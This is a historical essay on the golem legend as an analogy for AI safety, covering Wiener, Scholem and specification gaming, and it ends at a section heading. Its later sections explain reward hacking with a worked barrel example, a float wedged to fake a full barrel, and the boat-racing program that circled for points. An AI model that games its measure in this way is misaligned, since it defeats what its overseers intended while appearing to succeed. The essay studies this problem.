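# The Golem as an Analogy for AI Safety: Obedience, Silence, Growth and Unmaking

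## What is a golem, and which versions of the story do AI writers use?

A golem is an artificial man of Jewish tradition. A rabbi shapes it from clay or earth, brings it to life with Hebrew letters or a name of God, and usually has to turn it back into clay. Writers on artificial intelligence compare their subject to four features of the stories: the golem carries out orders literally, it cannot speak, it grows beyond its maker's reach, and its maker stops it by erasing a single letter. No early source contains all four, and the story of the most famous golem, the one from Prague, did not appear in print until the nineteenth century.

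### The word

The word *golem* appears once in the Hebrew Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the speaker says God's eyes saw "my golem", which translators render as "unformed substance" or "embryo". Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, traces its later meanings in an encyclopedia entry now online as Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*. The rabbis of the Talmud, the compilation of Jewish law and lore from late antiquity, used the word for anything unformed or imperfect, and philosophers later used it for matter without form. One talmudic legend calls Adam a golem in the first hours of his existence, when he had a body but no soul.

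Pirkei Avot, a collection of rabbinic sayings, uses "golem" as an insult. It contrasts seven marks of a golem, usually translated as "clod", with seven marks of a wise man. The clod interrupts, rushes to answer and does not admit what he has not heard, while the wise man does the reverse. The insult passed into Yiddish, where a *goylem* is a blockhead, and in modern Hebrew the word can mean a dull or helpless person, or the pupa of an insect. According to Scholem, "golem" became the fixed name for a man made by magic only in the 12th and 13th centuries, among Jewish pietists in Germany.

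### From the Talmud to Chelm

The oldest of these stories is a few sentences in the Talmud. Rava, a Babylonian sage, creates a man and sends him to a colleague, who speaks to him, gets no answer and tells him to return to his dust. In this version no errand goes wrong, the man does not grow, and a spoken command is enough to end him.

The German pietists turned this into a ritual. They treated the *Sefer Yetzirah* ("Book of Creation"), a short speculative work on how God made the world from letters and numbers, as a set of instructions. They shaped a figure from soil that nobody had worked and walked around it reciting combinations of letters until, as they believed, it rose. Then they walked the other way, reciting the letters backwards, and it sank. Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, his introduction to a 2016 museum exhibition, stresses that this golem had no practical function, and Scholem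 finds no mention of a practical benefit in any early source. This version of the story therefore has no servant that follows its orders too literally.

In other legends of the same family, the maker writes *emet*, "truth", on the golem's forehead, and erases the first letter, aleph, to leave *met*, "dead". Several writers held that a golem lacks an intellectual soul and so cannot speak, but others disagreed, and in one legend a golem warns its makers against idol worship and asks them to destroy it.

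Growth was the last element to enter the story. Jews in Germany had told stories of golems as working servants since the 15th century, but Scholem dates the servant that grows until it threatens the household to legends about Elijah of Chelm, a Polish rabbi who died in 1583. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, finds the pattern of today's story in a letter by Christoph Arnold, a Christian German poet, printed 91 years after Elijah's death, in 1674. Arnold's golem is silent, does housework, and grows a little every day. It wears the word *emet*, and its maker must remove the aleph to unmake it.

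The growth motif does not depend on Arnold alone. Jacob Emden, an 18th-century rabbi descended from Elijah, also recorded a growing golem, on his father's word. His account makes the motif easier to trust, because Arnold was an outsider and some of the Christian authors who wrote about golems in that period wanted to convict Jews of sorcery. Emden's ending differs from Arnold's in that Elijah tears away the holy name, with no wordplay on truth and death. An unnamed Polish kabbalist, writing between about 1730 and 1750, described Elijah's servant as a hard worker with *emet* hung around its neck and did not mention growth. In 1808 the folklorist Jakob Grimm published a short version that left out the rabbi and the town and presented making golems as something Polish Jews in general did. German Romantic writers took up Grimm's version.

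The table compares these stories with the later ones. "Literal obedience" here means that the golem follows the words of an order in a way that defeats its purpose.

| Version | The story in a line | Literal obedience | Silence | Growth | Unmaking by a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rava's man (Talmud, late antiquity) | A sage makes a man; a colleague sends him back to dust | No | Yes | No | No, a spoken command |
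| Letter rituals (Germany, 12th–13th centuries) | Mystics raise a clay figure and lower it again | No, it does no work | Usually | No | In some legends; the ritual reverses the whole recitation |
| Chelm golem (Arnold 1674, Emden 1748, Grimm 1808) | A household servant swells until its maker fears it | No, it simply obeys | Yes in Arnold and Grimm | Yes | Yes in Arnold and Grimm; Emden has the holy name |
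| Prague golem (in print from 1834) | Rabbi Loew forgets to take the slip from its mouth before the Sabbath | No | Not in the 1834 text | No | No, a slip bearing God's name |
| Yudel Rosenberg's book (1909) | The golem guards the Jews of Prague against false murder charges | Yes, in the household tales | Yes | No | No, the rite of creation in reverse |
| Stage and film (1915–1921) | Paul Wegener's films; H. Leivick's Yiddish play | No, it serves and then turns violent | Yes in Wegener; Leivick's golem speaks | No | No, an amulet in Wegener |

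Arnold's and Grimm's versions come closest to including all four motifs. They lack only the misread order, the motif AI writers use most.

### When did the golem come to Prague?

Judah Loew, the rabbi now nearly always associated with the golem, was a real and eminent scholar who died in 1609. Nobody who knew him mentions a golem, and Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, reports that no Hebrew work published in the 16th, 17th or 18th century shows any knowledge of one.

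Leiman cites two writers who discussed golems without mentioning Loew's. Silence is often poor evidence, since people leave out what everyone knows, but both writers had every reason to bring his up. Yedidiah Tiah Weil, a Talmudist born in Prague, argued in a 1780 sermon that golems had existed close to his own time. His list of famous ones included Elijah's and one by Avigdor Kara, a rabbi of Prague who died in 1439, but not Loew's. Saul Berlin, a rabbi writing in 1784, credited Loew with bringing the Prague castle down from heaven for a party, but when he gave an example of a golem immediately afterwards, he attributed it to another rabbi, Naftali.

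The date of the earliest known printed version of the Prague golem story has changed several times in twenty years. *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London* (Leiman, 2004) gave 1837 ("Maharal" is Loew's Hebrew acronym), and a source from 1836 turned up later. *The real new earliest known source in print for the Golem* (2011), a post on the blog On the Main Line, then pointed to *Der jüdische Gil Blas*, a comic novel that Joseph Seligmann Kohn published anonymously in 1834. In a long footnote on Prague's Old New Synagogue, Kohn lists the golem among the relics in the attic and tells the Sabbath story. One reader objected that a review of September 1834 mentions Loew but no golem, so Kohn might have added the passage to a later edition. The blogger reasonably answered that reviewers do not cover every line of a footnote.

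Later scholarship supports the blogger. Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*, trace the golem story and two other legends about Loew to Kohn's 1834 novel. Dekel and Gurley (2013), in *How the Golem Came to Prague*, describe how a tale told about various rabbis in various towns lost its names and places, as in Grimm's version, and was then set in Prague. The version that Leopold Weisel published in 1847, in an anthology of Bohemian Jewish tales, became the standard one for about sixty years.

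Nobody knows how much older the spoken legend is. Kohn wrote as though he were passing on local talk, and Scholem and Leiman both guess that the legend dates from the second half of the 18th century. Weil's list of 1780 makes that dating harder to hold with confidence but doesn't rule it out. No known text supports the 17th-century date given in *Brave New Golems* in the Jewish Review of Books, which may come partly from Arnold's letter about a different rabbi in a different country.

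### The manuscript from Metz

Most of what people now picture when they hear "golem" comes from *Nifla'ot Maharal* ("The Wonders of the Maharal"), a book that the Polish rabbi Yudel Rosenberg published in 1909. In it, Loew makes a golem in 1580 to protect the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false charge that Jews murdered Christians for their blood. He destroys the golem in 1590. Rosenberg presented the text as an eyewitness account by Loew's son-in-law. In his introduction, which the National Library of Israel quotes on its blog, he wrote that the text had lain hidden for three hundred years in the royal library of Metz.

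Scholars regard the manuscript as Rosenberg's invention, and Leiman's 2004 study explains why. Metz had no royal library. Rosenberg also has Loew meet Rudolf II as emperor in 1573, when Maximilian II still held the throne, and debate a Cardinal Johann Sylvester, who appears in no list of cardinals.

The best evidence is a sequel that Rosenberg published in 1913 and said came from the same library. In it, Loew recovers jewels stolen from the Belmore Street Museum in London in 1590. The museum, the thief and both curators come from a story Arthur Conan Doyle published in 1899, which Rosenberg could read in Russian. Rosenberg kept the thief's camera, even though his tale is set in 1590.

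Rosenberg's motive is less certain. Leviant (2008), in *Golem Revival*, notes that his Orthodox community looked down on fiction, and that a book by Loew's son-in-law would sell better than one by an obscure rabbi. Leiman defends Rosenberg as a writer of morally instructive historical fiction, citing a 1931 biography, written at least with Rosenberg's help and possibly by him, that classes the golem book as folk literature. The biography is fair evidence of how Rosenberg saw the book late in life, but Leiman's defense is hard to reconcile with the 1909 introduction, which gave readers no hint that the book was a novel.

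Stories about Loew's golem existed before Rosenberg, and he was not the first to make it a protector. Leviant says that earlier tales gave it only domestic chores, but in 1893 the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz published a satire in which the golem defends the Jews of Prague so thoroughly that they beg their rabbi to stop it. Rosenberg established the popular image of the golem as a protector and added comic tales of household orders gone wrong. Chaim Bloch reworked Rosenberg's stories in German, and Gelbin shows that Wegener's 1920 film largely follows Bloch's plot. Gustav Meyrink's novel *The Golem* (1915) made the name famous but has little to do with the old tale.

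### The golem that AI writers borrow

The golem in arguments about AI therefore combines several versions of the story. Its rabbi and city come from the Prague stories of the 1830s and 1840s, its growth and erased letter from Chelm, its silence from the Talmud, and its blundering obedience mostly from Rosenberg. The *Jewish Review of Books* essay gives a typical summary, in which Loew makes the golem to protect his community, loses control of it, and either takes the parchment from its mouth or rubs out a letter on its forehead. The reviewer adds that modern readings of the golem as runaway technology have moved far from the simple clay figure.

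Composites are fine as long as writers don't present them as the wisdom of centuries. Storytellers have always made them, and Gantt Gurley, in the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*, expects AI itself to inspire new legends of this kind. A warning about literal obedience that dates from 1909 may still be a good warning, but a writer can't support it by appealing to medieval tradition.

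A *specification* is a statement of what an AI system should do. It can be an instruction, a rule or the reward signal that steers the system's training. When a system satisfies the specification but defeats its purpose, researchers call this *specification gaming* and compare it to the golem's literal obedience.

*Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In the analogy, the erased letter stands for corrigibility, since the maker can stop the golem whenever he can reach its forehead.

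*Scaling* means improving AI systems by increasing computing power, data and model size. AI writers usually illustrate it with the Chelm golem, which gets stronger every day without anyone teaching it anything.

The golem's silence has no such standard counterpart. It is relevant to what a machine can tell people about itself and whether they should believe it.

The school physics analogy of the atom as a small solar system can help us judge whether any of these likenesses is useful. The parts match well enough, with the nucleus as the sun and the electrons as planets. But electrical attraction, not gravity, holds the electrons, and they do not travel in orbits, so a student who reasons from the picture will soon get wrong answers. The picture also omits the bonding between atoms, which is central to chemistry.

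A golem comparison needs the same three checks: which parts of the story correspond to which parts of the machine, whether the same mechanism produces the danger in both or they only look alike, and what the story leaves out that matters for the machine. Some omissions are obvious. A golem has one maker, who knows the word that brought it to life, while an AI system is built by hundreds of engineers, none of whom can point to where in it an ability is located.

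## How did the golem become a name for the computer?

In Israel in the 1950s, "the golem" was a nickname for the computer. Itamar Even-Zohar, a literary scholar, recalled it in *Golems* (1990), a set of messages on an academic email list by Fraade, Hardison and colleagues. He wrote that people called computers golems because the machines had no brains. He thought the joke was probably a reply to the Hebrew term then in use, which meant "electronic brain". Hebrew speakers had not yet coined *mahshev*, today's word for a computer. He also quoted a childhood song in which a "golem" is a stupid fellow who ought to pick up a hammer and get to work.

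One man's recollection more than thirty years later is not strong evidence, but it fits the everyday meaning of the word in Yiddish and Hebrew and requires no legend to explain it.

Many of the Israelis who used the nickname were probably thinking of WEIZAC, the country's first electronic computer. Engineers at the Weizmann Institute of Science built it in 1954 and 1955 (Corry and Leviathan, *WEIZAC*, 2019). The mathematician Chaim Pekeris led the project, and his team modelled the computer on the machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the National Library of Israel, it took up as much space as a large auditorium. It was easy to call a machine that big, with no understanding of what it was calculating, a golem.

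The joke was about stupidity. It took an American book to connect the golem with machines that learn.

### The golem in Wiener's title

Norbert Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name *cybernetics* to the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His book *God and Golem, Inc.* came out in 1964, a few weeks after his death. *Norbert Wiener On Man and His Machine*, a review by the future novelist Michael Crichton in Harvard's student newspaper, presented the book as a set of lectures from 1962, although Wiener wrote in the preface that he had completely rewritten them.

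Apart from the title, Wiener mentions the golem only twice in the book. The first mention is in a passage about sorcery, where he writes that as late as the 18th century the Inquisition would have condemned a scholar who claimed to build machines that learn or reproduce, unless the scholar had a powerful patron. His example of a scholar with such a patron is Rabbi Loew, who in Wiener's telling claimed to have breathed life into a clay golem and won over the Emperor Rudolf. Wiener adds that an inventor with a computer company behind him can now cast black spells for as long as he likes at no risk to himself. The comparison is about who protects magicians, and Wiener treats the legend as history.

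The other mention is in the last paragraph, where Wiener explains his title by calling the machine "the modern counterpart of the Golem of the Rabbi of Prague". The book treats creation by God, by people and by machines under one set of ideas, and the golem stands for the thing that people create. Much of it therefore concerns questions that sound theological, such as whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job, and whether a machine can make a copy of itself. Wiener does not mention the forgotten Sabbath, the daily growth or the erased letter.

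Collet (2008), in *Du Golem de Prague à celui de Rehovot*, gives the golem a larger place in Wiener's life. Wiener's parents hid from him that the family was Jewish, and he found out at fifteen. Collet writes that he later liked to present himself as Loew's spiritual descendant. If he did, there is little sign of it in his book, which mainly describes Loew as good at handling an emperor.

### Why Wiener thought learning machines were dangerous

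Wiener's argument about danger begins with a checkers program that Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote to improve with practice. A program of this kind scores every legal move with a weighted sum of features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. From time to time it reviews its past games and adjusts the weights so that positions typical of won games score higher. After a day or so of this training, Samuel's program beat him fairly consistently, though he was no expert at checkers and later learned to win again.

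Wiener defines learning in general in a similar way, as a system changing its own method to do better by some criterion of merit. If nobody can state a criterion, the system has nothing to learn. He compares that situation with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules.

He then retells three stories about magic: the Arabian Nights tale of a fisherman who lets a jinni out of a jar, Goethe's poem about the apprentice whose broom will not stop fetching water, and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. He concludes that magic is literal-minded and "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

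Wiener drew one moral from the stories of the monkey's paw, the jinni and the broom, but only the monkey's paw really shows it. The others go wrong for different reasons. The jinni has decided in advance to kill whoever frees it, so the fisherman's trouble has nothing to do with the wording of a wish. The broom does what the boy wants, but he has forgotten how to stop it.

The argument still holds, because it depends on the definition of learning and not on the stories. A learning machine improves only by its criterion, so anything the designer cares about but leaves out of the criterion will not influence what the machine does. The machine can also find methods its designer did not foresee, as Samuel's program did, so the designer cannot guard against bad methods simply by listing them.

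In checkers this is harmless, since all anyone wants is to win by the rules. Wiener worried about nuclear war, because he suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were both considering learning machines that would decide when to launch. No war had been fought with atomic weapons on both sides, so such a machine would have to train on war games, and somebody would have to define victory in them. If the definition didn't require one's own side to survive, the machine could win by sacrificing that side. Wiener thought many generals and missile companies would leave this requirement out, because they had reasons to play down the damage.

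A badly worded request often does little harm, because people can compare their progress with what they expected at that stage and change course if things are going wrong. Wiener calls this feedback. The danger grows when the feedback happens inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener writes that he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric sensors unless it had a handle that let him take over when it headed for a tree.

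Engineers of the time answered such worries by making devices "fail-safe". For instance, they could design a pump to empty itself rather than explode if it broke down. Wiener accepted that this works for dangers people already understand, but it is of little use against dangers nobody has recognised, because engineers cannot make a failure harmless if they have not thought of it. He considered fail-safe devices possibly necessary but certainly not sufficient.

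Wiener recommended keeping people in the process. For machine translation, he proposed that a human expert teach the machine by correcting it, much as a schoolteacher corrects pupils. The machine could also offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose, so that criticism started before the translation was complete. He wanted the same for medical diagnosis, where he thought a machine working without a doctor would sooner or later cause many deaths. This remedy requires an expert to consult, and Wiener saw that a nuclear war machine would have none.

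He had no example of a learning machine that had gone wrong because of a bad criterion, and the one he knew best had a perfect criterion. His 1964 conclusion was a prediction, based on the definition of learning and what he knew about generals, and it needs to be judged against later machines.

Most of this was already in print. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), a *Science* article based on a December 1959 lecture, uses the same three tales and the same war game but never mentions a golem. It puts a little more emphasis on speed, because a machine that works faster than people can follow may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could go bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. The power to stop the machine is useless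 without the information that it is time to stop. Wiener compares this to a patient with healthy muscles who cannot stand because he gets no signals from them about where his limbs are. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

That sentence is still one of the shortest statements of the specification problem. In the post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risks, quoted the passages on the war game and the apprentice and was struck by how much they overlapped with arguments on the forum.

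Wiener's concern about the people who own the machines was older still. In his introduction to a later edition of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Steve Heims quotes Wiener's 1947 judgment that there was only a "very slight hope" that the benefits of the new science would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power. The book's first edition warned against the selfish use of machines. Wiener said he kept the book's ideas in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he describes the gadget worshiper, a man who likes machines because they never talk back and because he can blame them for decisions he doesn't want to take responsibility for. Wiener's argument therefore depends on both a machine that follows its criterion too exactly and a person who is glad to leave the decision to it.

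### Golem Aleph

The Weizmann Institute's first computer began to fail in 1959, and its replacement was ready in 1963. Gershom Scholem heard about the new machine and suggested that Pekeris call it Golem Aleph, or Golem Number One. According to the National Library of Israel, Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem explain the name at the dedication. Scholem did so on 17 June 1965. If Even-Zohar remembered correctly, Israelis had already been making the joke for ten years, and Scholem was giving it a scholarly background.

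The name stayed in use, and Corry and Leviathan list the machines that followed WEIZAC as GOLEM and GOLEM B. JTA, the Jewish news agency, said in an undated report that the first Golem cost $800,000 and calculated to 19 decimal places, compared with 13 for the University of Illinois computer on which its designers had based it. It could plot ocean tides and currents. Pekeris was already planning a "Super Golem" to forecast the next day's weather.

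Scholem told the audience the Prague story of the forgotten Sabbath, but in his version the golem grows to a great size as it rages. The growth comes from the Chelm stories, so even the leading expert on the subject was combining two traditions. He then went through the similarities and differences between the golem and the computer one at a time.

His favourite comparison was between the Hebrew alphabet and binary code. Combinations of the 22 Hebrew letters bring a golem to life, and a computer runs on combinations of only two digits, zero and one. He said the old kabbalists would have been glad of the simplification. But the digits in a computer encode step-by-step instructions, whereas the letters give the golem life and its master must then tell it what to do. Even-Zohar joked that Loew invented software, because the golem ran only with a slip of paper in its mouth. The slip also powers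 the golem without instructing it, so it is more like a power supply than a program.

Scholem also compared their sources of energy, which are the name of God for the golem and electricity for the computer. He conceded that the two did not look alike, since the golem had the form of a man and the computer was an ugly piece of equipment, but he hoped the computer would turn out to have spiritual beauties inside.

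The golem had grown, while Scholem expected computers to shrink as engineers improved them. He was right about their physical size.

The last difference was the ability to learn. Scholem doubted that the golem of Prague could correct its own mistakes, but the new golem seemed able to learn and improve in some ways, and he congratulated the "modern Kabbalists" on doing better than the ancient ones. Five years earlier, Wiener had cited the same ability as proof that a machine can escape its maker's full control. Scholem was praising the feature on which Wiener's warning depends, though his speech was a set of jokes for a ceremony and it would be unfair to treat it as a theory of machine learning.

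He ended by complaining that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic and had preferred applied mathematics with its "sinister possibilities". He said he was resigned to this and told the golem and its creator, "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world".

Some retellings misdate the speech. Lilla's *Ignorance and Bliss* places it in 1969, which cannot be correct because the magazine *Commentary* printed the text in 1966. A German version, Scholem's *Der Golem von Prag und der Golem von Rehovot*, followed in 1970. The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* gives the correct month.

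A larger mistake is to think that any of Scholem's comparisons was about misread orders. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New ‘Golem’?* praises Scholem's foresight in naming the computer, and describes a golem that carries out orders without common sense as an example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually intend. That is Wiener's argument, and he made it with the story of the monkey's paw. Wiener's title and Scholem's speech made the golem the obvious symbol for computers, and people seem to have then attached the argument about literal-minded machines to it.

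The golem can now stand for almost any technology that seems powerful and hard to judge. Ambrus (2020), a theologian in Prague, uses it to describe Facebook.

### Would an intelligent golem be a person?

Azriel Rosenfeld was an ordained rabbi and a research professor of computer science at the University of Maryland. His essay *Religion and the Robot* (1966), published in the Orthodox journal *Tradition*, asked what people might owe to a machine, leaving aside what machines might do to people. He looked to golem stories for legal precedents. This was a narrower aim than seeking moral guidance from them, in which Charles Rubin's *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, in The New Atlantis, finds both promise and pitfalls.

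Rosenfeld used "robot" to mean a computer that could pass Alan Turing's test, in which an interrogator converses with the machine by teletype and cannot discover that it is not human, however long and cleverly he tries. Rosenfeld expected such a machine to demand the vote and union hours, and perhaps to ask for conversion to Judaism. Since no physical test can detect a soul, he looked at how Jewish law had decided who counts as human. He used the rule of thumb that if the law permits killing a creature, the creature is not legally human.

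Neither body shape nor intelligence determines whether someone is human in Jewish law. About 150 years before the essay, Eleazar Fleckeles, a rabbi in Prague, ruled that causing the death of a woman's severely deformed newborn, even indirectly, would be murder. One 17th-century rabbi had doubted whether people without understanding were fully human in law, but later authorities rejected the idea. Anyone with human parents therefore qualifies. It remained unclear whether a being without human parents ever could, and the closest precedent was the golem.

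The rabbi known as the Chakham Tzevi (1658–1718), a descendant of Elijah of Chelm, asked whether a golem could count toward a minyan, the quorum of ten for public prayer. He thought a golem made by a Jewish sage might qualify as Jewish because it would be like the sage's child. But he decided against counting it, because in the Talmud's story Rabbi Zeira turned Rava's artificial man back to dust, and Zeira would not have killed a human being. The Chakham Tzevi's son Jacob Emden, who also recorded the story of the growing golem of Chelm, added that Rava's man had no intelligence at all and ran errands like a trained dog.

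Several later rabbis agreed with the ruling and offered further reasons for it. Nearly all of them said that the golem lacked intelligence, but Rosenfeld noticed that none said it could not be human because it had no human parents. He concluded that an intelligent golem, one that could have answered Rabbi Zeira, might well have counted as human.

This is an argument from silence, but it is stronger than most because the rabbis were looking for extra reasons to exclude the golem and did not use the obvious one, its parentage. The argument's weakness is that they were ruling on a golem that could not speak. A rabbi who excluded that golem for lacking intelligence might still exclude one that could hold a conversation.

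Rosenfeld himself raised another objection, that making an intelligent golem may be beyond human power. The Maharsha, a commentator, wrote that Rava could not create "the power of the soul, which is speech". Another commentary, the Yad Ramah, says only that Rava received no help from above in giving his man speech. Rosenfeld thought this wording left room for someone else to succeed, and he suggested waiting to see.

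## Did the golem really follow orders too literally?

The golem follows orders too literally in one book, mainly in two comic chapters. Reference works present the trait as much more general. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Golem (Jewish folklore)* describes versions in which the golem always obeys, but so literally that it causes inconvenience and danger. The article draws the moral that the master should have chosen his words more carefully. It does not identify any of these versions, and neither does Rabbi Richard Baroff, who used the over-literal golem in the Atlanta Jewish Times to explain the alignment problem.

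The older stories give little support to the idea that the golem followed orders too literally. In Jakob Grimm's 1808 version, which *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* (1997) quotes at length, the golem "understands fairly well what is said or commanded", and its owners fear it only because it keeps growing. In the standard Prague story of 1847, as the University of Oregon retells it, the golem chops wood, fetches water and sweeps, and no errand goes wrong. The trouble comes from the forgotten Sabbath. The mystics' golems, which are earlier still, did no work, so they had hardly any orders to misread.

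### The water and the fish

The errands that go wrong are in Yudel Rosenberg's 1909 book, whose golem is called Yossele. Libraries catalogue Curt Leviant's English translation as Rozenberg (2007), *The golem and the wondrous deeds of the Maharal of Prague*. Two of its 24 headings cover errands, one about how Yossele carried water for Passover and the other about how he caught fish for Rosh Hashana, the Jewish new year. Both come straight after the golem's creation. The next chapter explains what the rabbi really used him for, and the stories about false murder charges follow.

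Jewish Magazine's *The Golem and the Passover Connection* (2008) retells the water story in full. The rabbi's wife wants a barrel of water, but she tells the golem to pour the water from the bucket into the barrel rather than to fill the barrel. Then she lies down to rest. The golem walks back and forth until the barrel overflows into the kitchen. She cannot stop him and has to fetch her husband, who sends the golem off to the study hall.

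Other retellings leave out the unlucky wording. In The Jewish Press (2014) and the Atlanta Jewish Times' *The Golem of Prague*, somebody orders the golem to fetch water and never tells him to stop. This changes who is to blame. "Fill the barrel" includes a stopping point, so if that order would have worked, the golem can tell when a barrel is full and the wife picked the wrong verb. If the order was just to fetch water, she said what anyone would say to a servant and relied on him to know that he should stop when the barrel was full.

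The golem is at fault in the fish story. In the Atlanta Jewish Times version, he fishes all day, and when somebody tells him there are too many fish, he takes the remark as an order to undo the job and tips the whole basket back into the lake.

These are short modern retellings, and the contrast between pouring and filling may be the magazine writer's own addition, but the flood goes back to Rosenberg. *Golem Week! Golem Week!* (2009), a post on the blog Wuthering Expectations that draws on Joachim Neugroschel's translation of Rosenberg's book, compares the rabbi's wife to Mickey Mouse and the golem to the broom.

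Elsewhere in the book the golem is much more capable. Charles Rubin writes in The New Atlantis that he serves as the synagogue's beadle without attracting attention and goes on missions outside the ghetto, where he has to pass for an ordinary man. Rubin calls this golem "perfectly reasonable in a literal-minded way". A golem who can do such work would presumably notice that he was standing in a puddle. The Forward's *A Lost Original Springs Up Anew* describes him as having enough understanding to carry out direct orders, and lists domestic comedy among the kinds of story in the book. Rosenberg made the golem stupid for a comic scene and intelligent when the plot required it.

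### Did Rosenberg take the flood from Goethe?

In Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an unstoppable broom causes a flood that ends only when the master comes home. The poem clearly resembles Rosenberg's chapter, and people have argued about which story came first.

The Jewish Press columnist attributes to Gershom Scholem a report that Goethe heard about the golem on a visit to the Prague ghetto and based his poem about the broom on it. *Golem as Gentile, Golem as Sabra* cites a weaker claim by Rabbi Ben Zion Bokser, that golem legends may have influenced Goethe's *Faust* indirectly, but this does not help explain the broom poem. The columnist's theory is hard to reconcile with the dates, since no known text puts a golem in Prague before 1834 and no known golem floods a house before Rosenberg's. Goethe also had a much closer model in a tale by Lucian, a Greek satirist of the second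 century, in which a man enchants a pestle to carry water and then can't stop it.

Borrowing in the other direction is quite likely but unproven. Rosenberg was willing to borrow, since he took the plot of his next book about the rabbi, names included, from Arthur Conan Doyle. According to The Forward, he read widely in secular literature, much of it apparently in Russian translation. Paul Dukas had set Goethe's ballad to music in 1897, and the piece was already popular. But the Prague golem was fetching water long before Rosenberg, and a writer looking for a joke about a tireless servant could have thought of the flood independently. The retellings also lack the axe and the second broom, the most memorable parts of the poem.

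The joke about the servant who does exactly what he is told is older than either of them. Till Eulenspiegel, the trickster of a German book printed in the early 16th century, does this in one job after another. When he asks a baker what to bake, the baker sarcastically answers "Owls and monkeys", so Eulenspiegel bakes them.

The motif of the golem that takes orders too literally is therefore late. The Posen Library's *Yudl Rosenberg* dates the Hebrew edition to 1904 and a reworked Yiddish one to 1909, whereas Shnayer Leiman, who reproduces title pages from Rosenberg's books, dates the Hebrew edition to 1909. Leiman's date looks safer, but the motif is late either way. The nearest earlier case is the overzealous protector in I. L. Peretz's 1893 satire, whose order has no limit, and Peretz was also a modern author.

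### The barrel in numbers

A late story can still be a good teaching example, and the water errand shows how specification gaming works. Suppose a barrel holds 100 litres and each trip to the river brings 10. The order is "carry water", so the obvious way to score the carrier is to count the litres carried. The household wants water in the barrel and a dry floor. Suppose it values each litre in the barrel at 1 and each litre spilled at −5.

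| Trips | Litres carried (the stated score) | Litres in the barrel | Litres spilled | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 100 | −400 |

For the first ten trips, the score and the true value are equal. Someone who tested the carrier for five or eight trips would conclude that the score measured good work perfectly. From the eleventh trip on, each trip adds 10 to the score and subtracts 50 from the true value. After twelve trips, the household is no better off than it was with an empty barrel. After twenty, the score is 200 and the true value is 100 minus 500, or −400.

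The simplest repair is a stop rule. In this example, "Stop when the barrel is full" ends the work after ten trips with a true value of 100, the best possible result.

A stopping rule can fail when the situation changes a little. "Stop after ten trips" is easier to check than "stop when the barrel is full", but if the barrel is already half full, 50 litres go in and 50 go on the floor. At one point for each litre delivered and minus five for each litre spilled, the errand scores 50 − 250 = −200. Waiting for a full barrel fails if the barrel leaks 10 litres between trips, because it never fills and the carrier never stops. Even without a leak, a machine that gets credit only for a full vessel has a reason to keep pouring if it can't be quite sure the vessel is full, as the AI safety researcher Nate Soares calculated for the apprentice's broom.

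The carrier also needs a way to tell that the barrel is full. Suppose a float rises with the water and trips a switch at the rim, and the carrier earns its score when the switch trips. It can get full marks by wedging the float up with a stick and leaving the barrel empty. A stop rule doesn't prevent this, because the carrier does stop, straight away. The rule adds a limit that was missing from the order, but it can't help when the score measures the wrong thing.

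No golem in these stories wedges the float. Yossele makes too many trips because he keeps repeating an instruction. He has no score and gains nothing from the extra water, so he has no reason to look for a cleverer way of carrying it. A system that has learned by trial and error to raise a score does have a reason, and if its score counts full buckets passing through the kitchen door, it may carry the same full bucket in and out all day.

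Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a real case of this in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course but none for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but it still scored about 20 percent more than human players did on average.

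### Not understanding, and not caring

When people complain that a machine took its orders too literally, they may mean that it did not understand what they wanted, as in the fish story. The remedy is more information, which could come from clearer wording, a machine that is better at language, or one that asks before it acts. This problem should shrink as machines become more capable.

The boat is a different case because nobody told the program in words to win the race, so there was no order to misunderstand. Its designers used points as a stand-in for racing well, and the program optimised the points. The designers have to fix the measure. Making the program more capable does not help and can make things worse, because a better searcher finds more ways to score points without racing well.

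Eulenspiegel shows a third kind of failure. He knows the baker doesn't want owls and bakes them anyway, so explaining the order again wouldn't help.

A machine can be trained on a faulty measure and also know what its trainers intended without acting on it. The first is a fact about the training, and the second is a fact about the system it produced. The boat program was trained on a faulty measure and had no concept of a race. A language model trained on a faulty measure may still be able to write a good essay on what its trainers wanted. One rough way to tell whether a system has misunderstood is to ask it what the person wanted. If it answers wrongly, it has misunderstood. If it answers correctly but has done something else, better instructions are unlikely to be enough. Norbert Wiener's remark that magic is literal-minded does not separate these cases, and in 1964 he had no machine that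 could answer the question.

### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

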